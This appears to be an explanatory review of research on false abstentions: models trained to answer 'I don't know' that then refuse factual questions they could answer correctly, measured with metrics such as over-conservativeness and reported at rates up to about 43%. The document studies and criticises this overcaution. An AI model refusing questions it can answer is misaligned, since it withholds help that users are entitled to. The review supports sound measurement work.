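# How often language models trained to say "I don't know" refuse questions they could have answered

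## What counts as a false abstention and how studies detect one

Large language models can answer many factual questions from what their parameters retained during training. When the parameters do not hold the answer, a model often produces a plausible wrong one. Researchers can train a model to reply "I don't know" instead. Such a reply is an abstention, meaning the model declines for lack of knowledge rather than because the request is unsafe.

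Training a model to say "I don't know" also makes it abstain on some questions that it used to answer correctly. These replies are false abstentions. The false abstention rate is the share of known questions on which the trained model abstains. A question is known if the starting model, meaning the model before abstention training, answers it correctly under a stated rule. Studies differ in their rules, their formulas and how they recognise abstentions, so two published percentages may not measure the same thing. Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions put to open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

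### How abstention training works

Researchers ask the starting model a set of questions with recorded answers, compare its replies with those answers, and mark each question as known or unknown. They then train the model to answer the known questions and to respond to the unknown ones with "I don't know" or a longer sentence to the same effect.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) called their method in *R-Tuning* refusal-aware instruction tuning. They took one answer per question from the starting model to sort the questions into known and unknown. Their main version kept the correct answer to every question, adding "I am sure" if the question was known and "I am unsure" if it was unknown. A variant replaced the answers to unknown questions with an expression of uncertainty. Only the variant produces abstentions, since a model trained on the main version still states an answer. Later work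 mostly uses "R-Tuning" to mean the variant. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as a widely adopted method that sets "I don't know" as the target.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built an "I don't know" dataset in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They sampled ten answers per question, and paired unknown questions with one fixed refusal sentence and known questions with a correct answer the model had generated.

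Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to use such data. The model receives a question, and training adjusts the parameters to make the target more probable. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the average negative log-probability of the target's tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues compute the loss over the answer and the statement of certainty, but not the question. Each question has a single target, so the training data contains no abstentions marked as mistakes.

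Preference training marks a false abstention as the worse reply, because it uses pairs of replies, one better and one worse. Cheng and colleagues prefer the correct answer to "I don't know" when the question is known, and "I don't know" to the model's wrong answer when it is unknown. They fine-tune the model on half of the dataset, then collect replies for the pairs on the other half. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference. Alternatively, the pairs can train a separate reward model that scores any reply. In best-of-n sampling, the fine-tuned model writes several replies, ten in this study, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the model's parameters so that high-scoring replies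 become more probable.

Reinforcement learning with an abstention reward doesn't need preference pairs. The model generates a reply, a rule scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more frequent. The rule ranks a correct answer above an abstention and an abstention above a wrong answer, for example with scores of 1, 0 and −1. With these scores, a model with probability p of being right averages 2p − 1 by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering scores higher only when p exceeds one half. The reward therefore encourages some false abstentions. If a model gets a question right four times in ten, "I don't know" scores higher on average than answering, although a lenient rule would count the question as known. *Abstain-R1* (2026) is a recent example of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. It compares the resulting model with a version that had only supervised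 training, and the comparison includes false refusals. PPO can be used for both this and preference training, but the score here comes from a fixed rule instead of a model of preferences.

### Why "known" needs a rule

A model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. The knowledge threshold is the fraction of sampled answers that must be correct for a question to count as known. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 samples before it is trained to abstain. The question counts as known at a threshold of 0.1 but as unknown at 1.0, where the training data pair it with "I don't know". If the trained model abstains on the question, a study that uses the 0.1 threshold records a false abstention, while a study that uses 1.0 records the same reply as a correct abstention.

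Cheng and colleagues use a threshold of 1.0 in their main experiments, which is demanding because a single miss makes a question unknown. If samples are independent, a question that the model gets right 95% of the time still has about a 40% chance of at least one miss in ten samples. A threshold of 0.1 is too lenient, because a question with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of passing. The known set then includes many lucky guesses, and abstaining on those questions is hardly a fault.

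A rule based on a single answer takes less computation but is noisier. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, measured this kind of noise on a different task, a multiple-choice test of social bias that offers "unknown" as an option. Rath ran the same small models twice without any training in between. Depending on the model, from under 1% to 27% of the items first answered "unknown" received stereotyped answers on the second run. Rath therefore reports only the change beyond this run-to-run variation. Comparisons of factual answers before and after training face a similar problem, though the noise may arise elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues searched the replies of their starting model, Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, for phrases such as "I don't know" and found very few. With a starting model like that, most of the noise is in which questions count as known.

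Some studies do not test what the starting model could answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) measures refusals on UnknownBench, which mixes ordinary questions with questions built on false premises or invented concepts. The benchmark labels each question answerable or unanswerable based on how it was written. A model that declines an "answerable" question may not have the answer, in which case the abstention is correct. Refusal figures from such tests are therefore not false abstention rates, even when they have a similar name.

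Three question sets come up repeatedly:

- TriviaQA is a large collection of trivia questions with short recorded answers.
- Natural Questions consists of real queries that people typed into Google's search engine.
- MMLU is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects.

The method of checking answers also affects which questions count as known. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, Cheng and colleagues accept a reply if the recorded answer appears in it. They cite earlier work in which this method agreed with human judgement about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and more than 80% on Natural Questions. When all ten samples must pass, one correct answer in unexpected wording makes the question count as unknown. MMLU has the opposite weakness, because a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A rule based on a single answer therefore counts many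 questions as known that the model cannot answer.

### Comparing replies before and after training

A study collects one reply to each question from the starting model and one from the trained model. Each question then falls into one of nine cells, and the letter in each cell stands for the number of questions there.

| Before training | After: correct | After: wrong | After: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
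| Correct | a | b | c (false abstention) |
| Wrong | d | e | f |
| Abstains | g | h | i |

The false abstentions are in cell c, at the top right. Three scores use the table:

- Over-conservativeness = c ÷ (a + b + c)
- Prudence = (f + i) ÷ (e + f + h + i)
- Honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

Over-conservativeness is the false abstention rate under the single-answer rule. Prudence is the trained model's abstention rate on questions that neither it nor the starting model answers correctly. It excludes cells d and g, where the trained model now answers correctly, because abstaining on those questions would be undesirable.

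In an invented example, a starting model is asked 100 questions. It gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and abstains on 5. Of the 50 questions it first got right, the trained model gets 38 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on 10. Of the 45 it first got wrong, it gets 3 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 30. Of the 5 it first abstained on, it gets 1 wrong and abstains on 4. Over-conservativeness, the false abstention rate, is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Prudence is 34 ÷ 47, or about 72%, and honesty is about 76%. The correct-answer share, measured over all questions asked, falls from 50% to 41%. That drop of 9 points is less than half the false abstention rate, partly because it is measured over 100 questions instead of 50 and partly because newly correct answers offset some of the losses.

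Honesty can be misleading as a headline figure because it can rise while false abstentions increase, if prudence improves enough to outweigh them. A model that never abstains scores 50% on honesty, since its over-conservativeness and prudence are both zero, and a model that abstains on everything also scores 50%.

Scores with the same name can also be calculated differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), defines over-conservativeness as abstentions divided by all questions that deserve an answer, but people label which questions deserve one. Its version of prudence also counts answerable questions that the model got wrong, which the nine-cell version leaves out.

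Other common scores cannot be used to calculate cell c. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy as the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model answered, so a model that answers only one question in a hundred scores 100% if that answer is correct. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined this score in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, along with several others calculated from only the share of correct answers and the overall refusal rate. One of them, an F-score that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, varied by up to 70% when the researchers changed only the prompt, to encourage or discourage refusals.

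Pan and colleagues propose asking the model twice. The model may refuse questions on the first pass, but a second prompt makes the same model answer every question it refused. A correct answer on the second pass suggests that the refusal was unnecessary. This method doesn't require access to the starting model, but it measures only what the trained model can still do. If training damaged the model's recall of a fact, the second pass would not count the refusal as false, while a comparison with the starting model would.

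*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents along with the questions, measures the starting model's accuracy on the questions that the trained model refused. Because the result is a share of refusals rather than of known questions, a model that refuses very few questions could do badly on this measure and still have a low false abstention rate.

### From four groups to a false abstention rate

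Cheng and colleagues sort replies into four groups instead of nine:

- Answered correctly: the model does not refuse, and its answer is right.
- Rightly refused: the model refuses a question marked unknown.
- Wrongly refused: the model refuses a question marked known.
- Answered wrongly: the model does not refuse, and its answer is wrong.

The shares add up to 100% of all questions asked, so the wrongly refused share is not yet a false abstention rate. It needs a different denominator:

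False abstention rate = wrongly refused share ÷ share of questions marked known

For Llama-2-7b-chat on the TriviaQA test questions, the known share is 45.05%. If the model wrongly refused 9% of all the questions, its false abstention rate would be 9/45.05, or about 20%.

Dividing "wrongly refused" by the sum of "answered correctly" and "wrongly refused" would give a different rate, because that sum is not the number of known questions. The question with 6 correct samples out of 10 is marked "unknown" at a threshold of 1.0, but the trained model may well answer it correctly, and it would then count as "answered correctly". The sum also leaves out known questions that the trained model now gets wrong. For the study's supervised model, the two shares add up to 47.81%, which is more than the share of questions marked known.

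When a table reports only the shares of questions answered correctly and rightly refused, the share wrongly refused is uncertain. The remaining share includes both wrong refusals and wrong answers, so it is only an upper limit on wrong refusals.

### Recognising an abstention

To use any of these formulas, researchers need a way to tell abstentions from answers, but some replies mix the two. Wen and colleagues call such replies partial abstentions. If the recorded answer to a question is Canberra and a model replies "I'm not sure, but it may be Canberra", the reply could count as an abstention, a correct answer or neither, depending on the study's method.

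The oldest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "not sure". It takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it would probably count the Canberra reply as an abstention. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports many false positives of this type in yes-or-no decisions, where models first objected to the request and then complied. The study addressed this by checking for an answer before checking for a refusal. Phrase lists also miss abstentions whose wording isn't on the list. *SEAT* (2025) added human annotation because string matching may confuse real abstentions with stock refusals and noncommittal speculation. Its annotators did not count partial guesses or vague hedging as abstentions.

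Cheng and colleagues trained their models to refuse with one fixed sentence, then searched the output for that sentence. This test counts the Canberra reply as a correct answer. It misses refusals when a model changes the wording, as their DPO model occasionally did on questions about invented entities. The researchers then searched for a shorter part of the sentence, "I am not sure what the answer is". Any abstention the search misses is counted as a wrong answer, which makes the false abstention rate look lower than it is.

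*REIN* (2026) requires a marked final answer and ignores everything before it, so doubts in the model's reasoning do not count as abstentions. A final answer that both abstains and gives a substantive answer is invalid and counts as neither an abstention nor an answer. A study that leaves invalid replies out of its totals could hide a change in how often the model gives them.

Multiple-choice tests need a program that extracts the chosen letter. Rath warns against a common fallback that takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the reply, which in that study would have contaminated up to 91% of the extracted answers for the worst-affected models. Such a rule can turn an abstention like "I am not certain" into a choice of option A.

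The most flexible method is a judge model, a second language model that reads the question and the reply and labels the reply. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for safety testing, lists it beside keyword search and purpose-trained classifiers and notes that it handles nuance better. The judge's errors can still be large enough to matter. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, labelled 300 replies by hand and used half of them to test three judges. Precision is the share of the judge's "abstention" labels that were right, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge caught. The last column is calculated here from the study's published accuracy, precision and recall, and is approximate because those figures are rounded.

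| Judge model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Real answers mislabelled as abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88% | 86% | 83% | about 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 88% | 94% | 75% | about 3% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% | about 2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues chose the smallest judge, which had the best recall and cost the least. That is reasonable for their purpose of catching abstentions on unanswerable questions, but this judge would be the worst of the three for counting false abstentions. If a model abstains on 10% of the questions it could answer, the rate measured with this judge would be about 16%, compared with roughly 10% with GPT-4o. The hand-labelled replies came from a deliberately varied set that included false premises and matters of opinion, so the judges probably make fewer errors on short trivia answers.

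Other checks point in the same direction, to varying degrees. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), judge and human agreed on 84 of 100 replies, and in 10 of the 16 disagreements only the judge labelled the reply an abstention. The judge in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests models that carry out tasks, differed from the human majority on 4 of 200 replies, and in all four it mislabelled an answer as an abstention. A second round with outside annotators found one error in each direction among 80 replies. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports 96% agreement with manual labels, but its guidelines count a request for clarification as an abstention, whereas a template search would not.

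## Comparing each question before and after training: the over-conservativeness scores

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) introduced the over-conservativeness score, the prudence score and the nine-cell table behind both. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 chat models to abstain. The 13-billion-parameter model then abstained on 10 to 16% of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly before this training, depending on how they built the training data. Some of the replies counted as abstentions probably apologised for not knowing and then gave the right answer.

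### Four ways to build the training data

The researchers put TriviaQA questions to the starting model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token. They drew 8,000 questions at random from a pool split evenly between those it got right and those it got wrong. They then sampled ten more answers to each question at temperature 1, where the wording and sometimes the answer vary. Three of the four training variants use a knowledge threshold of 0.1, so a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is correct. The researchers say the model could hardly be expected to know the answers to around a quarter of the training questions. Since it had missed about half of them at temperature 0, the lenient threshold probably moved many missed questions into the known group.

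- **Absolute** pairs each known question with one of the model's own correct answers, and each unknown question with a fixed apology for not being able to answer.
- **Confidence-Num** uses the same labels but puts a percentage in front of the answers to known questions. If nine of the ten samples were correct, the target begins by stating about 90% confidence.
- **Confidence-Verb** replaces the percentage with one of five phrases, ranging from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that".
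- **Multisample** has no threshold. Each of the ten samples becomes a separate training example, which keeps the answer if it was correct and has an apology in its place if it was wrong. A question with six correct samples produces six examples with an answer and four with an apology.

Absolute rarely trains the model to abstain on questions it usually gets right, but Multisample does so regularly, in proportion to the model's errors. If the trained model reproduces those proportions, the apology becomes its most probable reply once it would be wrong about half the time. This works like a knowledge threshold near 0.5, and the threshold may be even higher because the apology's wording varies less than that of the correct answers.

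For the test, Yang and colleagues took one reply per question at temperature 0. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "I apologize" or "I'm not able to". The list does not include "not sure", so hedged replies from Confidence-Verb counted as answers.

The starting model received only the question, while the trained models also received an instruction that allowed them to say they could not answer. The scores therefore reflect both the training and the instruction. The instruction alone made the untrained 13B model abstain on 12.50% of its known questions.

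### Results on TriviaQA

The TriviaQA test set has 9,960 questions. The starting model answered 73.71% of them correctly and never abstained, so about 7,340 questions count as known. The second row of the table shows a control model trained on the same 8,000 questions, but with the recorded answers in place of the apologies.

| 13B model | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
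| Starting model | 0% | 0% | 73.71% |
| Control without abstentions | 0% | 0% | 71.47% |
| Absolute | 47.70% | 9.94% | 71.30% |
| Confidence-Num | 61.11% | 12.38% | 69.80% |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.91% | 10.68% | 73.34% |
| Multisample | 67.72% | 15.89% | 68.88% |

Absolute abstained on about 730 known questions and Multisample on about 1,170. Absolute and Confidence-Verb differ by only about 54 questions, which could be due to chance in the choice of test questions. Multisample's rate is too much higher to be explained that way.

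The trade-off between catching more errors and adding false abstentions varies by method. Confidence-Verb scores 11 points higher than Absolute on prudence and less than one point higher on over-conservativeness. Multisample scores 9 points higher than Confidence-Verb on prudence, but also 5 points higher on over-conservativeness. Multisample still has the best honesty score, 75.91%.

### Why accuracy falls by less than the abstentions suggest

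Known questions made up 73.71% of the test, and Multisample abstained on 15.89% of them, or 11.7% of all questions. If nothing else had changed, accuracy would have fallen by 11.7 points, but it fell by 4.8.

One reason is that the trained model correctly answers some questions that the starting model got wrong. The other is that a reply containing both an abstention phrase and the right answer counts as an abstention in the over-conservativeness score but as a correct answer in the accuracy figure.

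With the letters from the nine-cell table now standing for shares of all questions, the calculation is:

Fall in accuracy = b + c − d − m

As before, b covers questions whose answers went from correct to wrong, c those that went from correct to an abstention, and d those that went from wrong to correct. The new term, m, is the share of replies that contain both an abstention phrase and the right answer. The cells for questions the starting model abstained on are empty.

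| Variant | Known questions abstained on, as a share of all questions (c) | Fall in accuracy | Difference (d + m − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 7.3 points | 2.4 points | 4.9 points |
| Confidence-Num | 9.1 points | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| Confidence-Verb | 7.9 points | 0.4 points | 7.5 points |
| Multisample | 11.7 points | 4.8 points | 6.9 points |

The published TriviaQA scores don't separate the two reasons. But if there were no mixed replies, the Multisample model would have had to answer at least 26% of the questions the starting model missed. That seems a lot for training that wasn't meant to teach new facts, so mixed replies probably explain part of the difference.

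Accuracy can also fall without any abstentions. The control model's accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 2.2 points, almost as much as Absolute's, but its over-conservativeness was zero because it gave a wrong answer to every question it stopped getting right.

### Questions the model was sure to know

Mixed replies are easier to detect on a set of questions the starting model always answers correctly. Yang and colleagues built one by asking the model to write simple questions with short answers on 22 topics. They removed near-duplicates, had ChatGPT check the answers, and discarded every question the starting model then got wrong. The remaining 1,000 questions form the PKQA set, where "PK" stands for "prior known".

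Multisample's replies contained an abstention phrase on 94 of these questions, yet 962 of its 1,000 replies counted as correct. Since only 38 replies lacked the right answer, at least 56 of the 94 replies with an abstention phrase must have contained the right answer too.

| Variant | Replies with an abstention phrase | Replies without the right answer | Abstentions that contained the right answer |
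|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 8.0% | 4.1% | at least 3.9 points |
| Confidence-Num | 5.1% | 4.0% | at least 1.1 points |
| Confidence-Verb | 3.6% | 3.2% | at least 0.4 points |
| Multisample | 9.4% | 3.8% | at least 5.6 points |

The third column also gives an upper limit on abstentions that withheld the answer. By that stricter measure, the false abstention rate is at most 3.2 to 4.1%, depending on the variant, and Multisample no longer stands out.

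This calculation depends on ChatGPT's judgments of whether each reply was correct. ChatGPT was given the question and the reply but no recorded answer. If it marked some bare apologies as correct, the number of mixed replies is too high and the upper limits are too low.

The phrase search also counts some answers as refusals. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives an example in which a model named the guitarist featured on the song "Can't Hold Me Down", and the search counted the answer as a refusal because of the song's title. The overcount was larger for Llama 3.1 8B because its written reasoning often contained refusal phrases. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports the rate of mixed replies alongside the refusal rate, so readers don't have to infer how many replies were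 mixed.

The researchers also built a counterpart to PKQA, with 1,000 questions about who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023. The starting model could not have known the answers. Absolute abstained on only 34.2% of them, compared with 79.9% for Confidence-Verb, 86.2% for Multisample and 87.3% for Confidence-Num. Absolute therefore did worse than both Confidence variants on both sets, abstaining less on questions the model could not know and more on questions it surely knew.

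### Harder questions and multiple choice

Yang and colleagues tested the same 13B models on Non-AmbigQA, which contains 5,325 clearly worded questions from Natural Questions. None of the training questions came from this source. The starting model answered 49.63% correctly.

| Variant | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 30.98% | 9.80% | 47.51% |
| Confidence-Num | 47.30% | 12.22% | 47.02% |
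| Confidence-Verb | 51.11% | 13.62% | 49.54% |
| Multisample | 64.73% | 24.37% | 44.26% |

Accuracy can barely change even when a model refuses many questions it could have answered. The Confidence-Verb model abstained on 13.62% of its known questions, or 6.8% of all questions, while its accuracy fell by only 0.09 points.

Multisample's rate rose from 15.89% on TriviaQA to 24.37% here, but Absolute's hardly changed. This is likely because a harder set has more questions that the model gets right only some of the time, which Multisample had learned to abstain on and Absolute had learned to answer.

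The models trained only on TriviaQA rarely abstained on MMLU, the multiple-choice set. Over-conservativeness was 1.03% for Confidence-Verb and 4.15% for Multisample, with prudence below 10% for both. When the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the 8,000 training questions from TriviaQA, Confidence-Verb's over-conservativeness rose to 5.30% and Multisample's rose to 44.61%, the highest of any trained model in the study. Multisample's accuracy fell to 33.73%, compared with 47.17% for the starting model.

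Many of those 44.61% may have been reasonable abstentions. Suppose the starting model either knows an answer or guesses at random among the four options. With an accuracy of 47.17%, it would know about 30% of the answers and guess another 18% correctly, so lucky guesses would make up more than a third of the questions counted as known.

### Other model sizes and families

The appendix reports the same TriviaQA test with Confidence-Verb on five more models. The researchers selected a new set of training questions for each model, because each answers different questions correctly.

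| Starting model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Prudence | Over-conservativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 84.55% | 83.10% | 51.44% | 6.51% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 73.71% | 73.34% | 58.91% | 10.68% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 69.07% | 68.12% | 56.04% | 11.43% |
| Baichuan2-Chat 7B | 58.86% | 51.24% | 64.53% | 15.80% |
| Qwen-Chat 7B | 44.43% | 49.60% | 51.13% | 14.08% |
| InternLM-Chat 7B | 41.93% | 38.24% | 56.98% | 15.35% |

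Models that answered more questions correctly before training generally abstained on a smaller share of those questions afterwards. Model size alone does not explain this, since the share ranges from 11.43% to 15.80% among the four 7B models. A model that knows fewer answers may also be less sure of the ones it knows, but six models from four families are too few to separate this effect from the effects of other differences between the models.

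Qwen-Chat is the clearest case of gains outweighing losses. Its accuracy rose by 5.2 points even though it abstained on 14.08% of its known questions.

### Paired measurements from 2026

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) track the same change from correct answers to abstentions without using the over-conservativeness score. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* studies TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method whose abstention reward uses scores of 1, 0 and −1. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters separately on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects. The models reasoned step by step before answering.

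The study reports how many questions each trained model abstained on, and what share of those the starting model had got wrong. The rest of the abstentions are false abstentions:

False abstention rate = abstention rate × (1 − share of abstentions that were wrong before) ÷ starting accuracy

For example, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 49.40% of Natural Questions after training. The starting model had answered 12.64% of those abstained questions correctly, or 6.2% of all questions. The study's error rates imply a starting accuracy of 33.1%, so the false abstention rate is 18.9%. The same calculation gives the other rows.

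| Questions | Starting model | Correct before | False abstention rate | Change in correct-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.7% | 3.6% | −0.4 points |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3 8B | 67.1% | 5.3% | −1.0 points |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2% | 6.2% | +0.7 points |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.2% | 9.6% | +0.2 points |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3 8B | 36.7% | 20.4% | −5.1 points |
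| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 33.1% | 18.9% | −3.0 points |
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 21.4% | −3.5 points |
| PopQA | Qwen3 8B | 22.3% | 39.5% | −8.6 points |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 19.6% | 33.9% | −5.6 points |

The false abstention rate rises steeply as the starting model's accuracy falls, as it did in the older supervised results. One training method produces rates from 3.6% to 39.5%, so it is hard to judge a method by this rate without knowing the starting accuracy.

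These results also show that newly correct answers can matter even without mixed replies. The judge labelled only the final answer, as correct, wrong or an abstention, and newly correct answers still outnumbered newly wrong ones in all nine cases, by up to 5.1% of all questions. On TriviaQA, the trained Qwen2.5 model answered more questions correctly than before, even though it abstained on 6.2% of those it had previously answered correctly.

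TruthRL's rates on TriviaQA are lower than the 9.94 to 15.89% for the supervised 13B Llama 2 model, but the models, prompts and treatment of mixed replies all differ. In the newer study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also trained the same three models with R-Tuning, the supervised method, which allows a closer comparison. They did not publish question-by-question changes for R-Tuning, but its answer rate sets a minimum for the share of known questions each model refused. Qwen2.5 got 60.2% of TriviaQA questions right before training and answered 48.6% after R-Tuning. Even if it had known every question it still answered, it must have abstained on known questions making up 11.6% of the test, or 19% of those it had known. The minimum is 10% for Qwen3 and 9% for Llama 3.1.

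All three minimums are above TruthRL's rates for the same models. However, this study used R-Tuning's main version, which still states an answer, and counted every "unsure" reply as an abstention. Some of those abstentions may have contained the right answer. The training targets also left out the reasoning that the reinforcement-learning prompts asked for.

Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted lost and newly correct answers for a 3-billion-parameter model that had already been fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions about images. A second round of supervised training taught it to choose "none of the above" when, for example, the correct option was missing or the image did not match the question.

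After this second round, the model lost 140 (2.9%) of its roughly 4,900 correct answers to answerable questions. It also corrected 33 earlier errors, so accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. With another training method, which adds a signal for how well the image and text match, the model lost 62 correct answers (1.3%) and gained 41, so accuracy fell by 0.37 points. Some of the lost answers were switches to a wrong option rather than abstentions, so 2.9% and 1.3% are upper limits on the two false abstention rates.

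Zhang also tracked 57 answers that the model had learned only in the first round of fine-tuning. After ordinary abstention training, the model lost 34 of them (60%), compared with about 2% of the other correct answers. The 57 come from only 28 groups of related images, so the exact share is uncertain, but the gap is consistent with abstention training affecting insecure knowledge most.

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained image models on questions that were 60% known and 40% unknown, and called the refusal of known facts an "alignment tax". Their main results give only the shares of correct answers and correct abstentions, without counts that pair each question's results before and after training. The supervised 7B model, tested without examples in the prompt, answered 34.4% of questions correctly and correctly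 abstained on 32.7%, so its false abstention rate could be anywhere from 0 to 55%.

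## Counting refusals of questions the model reliably knows: supervised results from the "I don't know" dataset

The over-conservativeness score counts a question as known after a single correct answer. In January 2024, Cheng and colleagues used a stricter rule that required Llama-2-7b-chat to answer correctly ten times out of ten. After supervised training, the model refused about 43% of the questions it had answered correctly all ten times.

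### Building the dataset

The researchers used about 90% of TriviaQA's 87,622 training questions to train the model and the rest to choose among versions of it. The answers to TriviaQA's test questions are not public, so they tested the model on the development set of 11,313 questions.

They drew the ten answers at temperature 1.0, leaving out the least probable tokens at each step. The targets for known questions were the model's own correct answers, so these examples did not teach it new facts. The refusal sentence was the target whether nine of the ten answers to a question were correct or none were.

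The researchers trained the model for ten passes over the data and kept the version that did best on the validation questions. In the test, the model gave one reply to each question at temperature 0. The prompt contained only the question, with no instruction about refusing.

### From four shares to a rate of 43%

The supervised model answered 28.57% of the test questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly. It rightly refused 46.19% and wrongly refused 19.24%. Before training, 45.05% of the questions were known, which leaves 54.95% unknown. Subtracting the refusals from each group gives the number of questions the model answered:

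| Share of all test questions | Known | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 19.24% | 46.19% | 65.43% |
| Answered, correctly or wrongly | 25.81% | 8.76% | 34.57% |
| Total | 45.05% | 54.95% | 100% |

The false abstention rate needs only the "known" column:

19.24 ÷ 45.05 = 42.7%

That is about 2,180 refusals among roughly 5,100 known questions. For unknown questions, the refusal rate was 46.19 ÷ 54.95, or 84%. The model was about twice as likely to refuse an unknown question as a known one, but 29% of its refusals were false abstentions. With this many known questions, the sampling error on the 42.7% is only about 1.4 points either way, though a second training run might differ by more.

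The model answered 28.57% of all questions correctly, but the known questions it attempted make up only 25.81% of the total. It must therefore have correctly answered at least 2.76% of the total, or about 310 questions, from those marked unknown. That figure could be as high as 8.76% if every answer it gave to an unknown question was correct. This means the model still answered between 44% and 57% of the known questions correctly.

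Most of the refused questions in the "known" column were ones the model could answer reliably. If samples are independent, a question the model gets right half the time has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten times in a row, and one it gets right 80% of the time has only an 11% chance. Lucky guesses, a common explanation for lost correct answers, are therefore a weak explanation here. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar recipe for a Microsoft model, with refusals as targets where the base model was usually wrong. It predicts fewer correct answers after such training because some of the earlier ones were lucky guesses.

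The rate is also high compared with the over-conservativeness scores. Yang and colleagues trained the same 7B model with their Confidence-Verb variant, and it abstained on 11.43% of the TriviaQA questions it had answered correctly once. The rate from Cheng and colleagues is almost four times as high, even though their stricter rule for "known" should lower it, since the model is surer of the questions that remain. The most likely reason is the training labels. Yang and colleagues trained their model to refuse only questions it had missed in all ten samples, while Cheng and colleagues trained theirs to refuse any question it had missed even once. The two studies also differ in their prompts, amount of training data and treatment of hedged answers, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

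The 43% figure applies only to supervised training. The DPO, PPO and best-of-n versions in the same study answered between 36% and 39% of the test questions correctly, more than the supervised version did.

### Why 45.05% is not the starting model's accuracy

The known share is the percentage of questions that the starting model got right ten times out of ten. It is not a "before" score for the trained model, whose accuracy is the percentage of questions it got right in a single reply. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CRaFT, a method for choosing training examples that reduces over-refusal, compares the two figures directly. Citing results from Cheng and colleagues to show the problem, it reports that accuracy "falls from 45.05% to 28.57%" on TriviaQA and from 24.65% to 15.93% on Natural Questions. The first number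 in each pair is the known share, and the second is the trained model's accuracy.

Known questions alone bring the starting model's average accuracy over the ten samples to 45.05%, and any correct answer to another question raises it. Zhu and colleagues also tested the untrained model, which answered 54.0% of TriviaQA and 29.3% of Natural Questions correctly. Yang and colleagues measured 69.07% on a slightly different set of TriviaQA questions, so the figure depends a good deal on the prompt and on how a study checks answers.

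The misreading makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it was. Measured from 54.0%, the fall on TriviaQA would be about 25 points instead of 16.5. This estimate is rough because the before and after figures come from different studies.

Subtracting 28.57 from 45.05 still gives a lower bound on the loss. Even if every correct answer had gone to a known question, 16.48 points' worth of known questions would be left without one. Training therefore made the model lose correct answers to at least 37% of its known questions, either by refusing them or by answering them wrongly. The subtraction cannot separate the two, and it understates the loss because correct answers to unknown questions offset part of it. Wrong refusals alone make up 19.24 points. Correct answers to unknown questions exceed wrong answers to known ones by 2.76 points, and subtracting this from 19.24 gives 16.48.

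Cheng and colleagues may have encouraged the confusion by calling 45.05% an upper bound on the share of correct answers. A trained model could exceed that figure, because their definition of a correct answer includes correct answers to questions that weren't marked known.

### Natural Questions and ALCUNA

The TriviaQA-trained model was also tested on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. The starting model knew 24.65% of them by the ten-out-of-ten rule. The trained model answered 15.93% correctly and rightly refused 53.99%. The remaining 30.08% were wrong refusals or wrong answers, which the published results do not separate.

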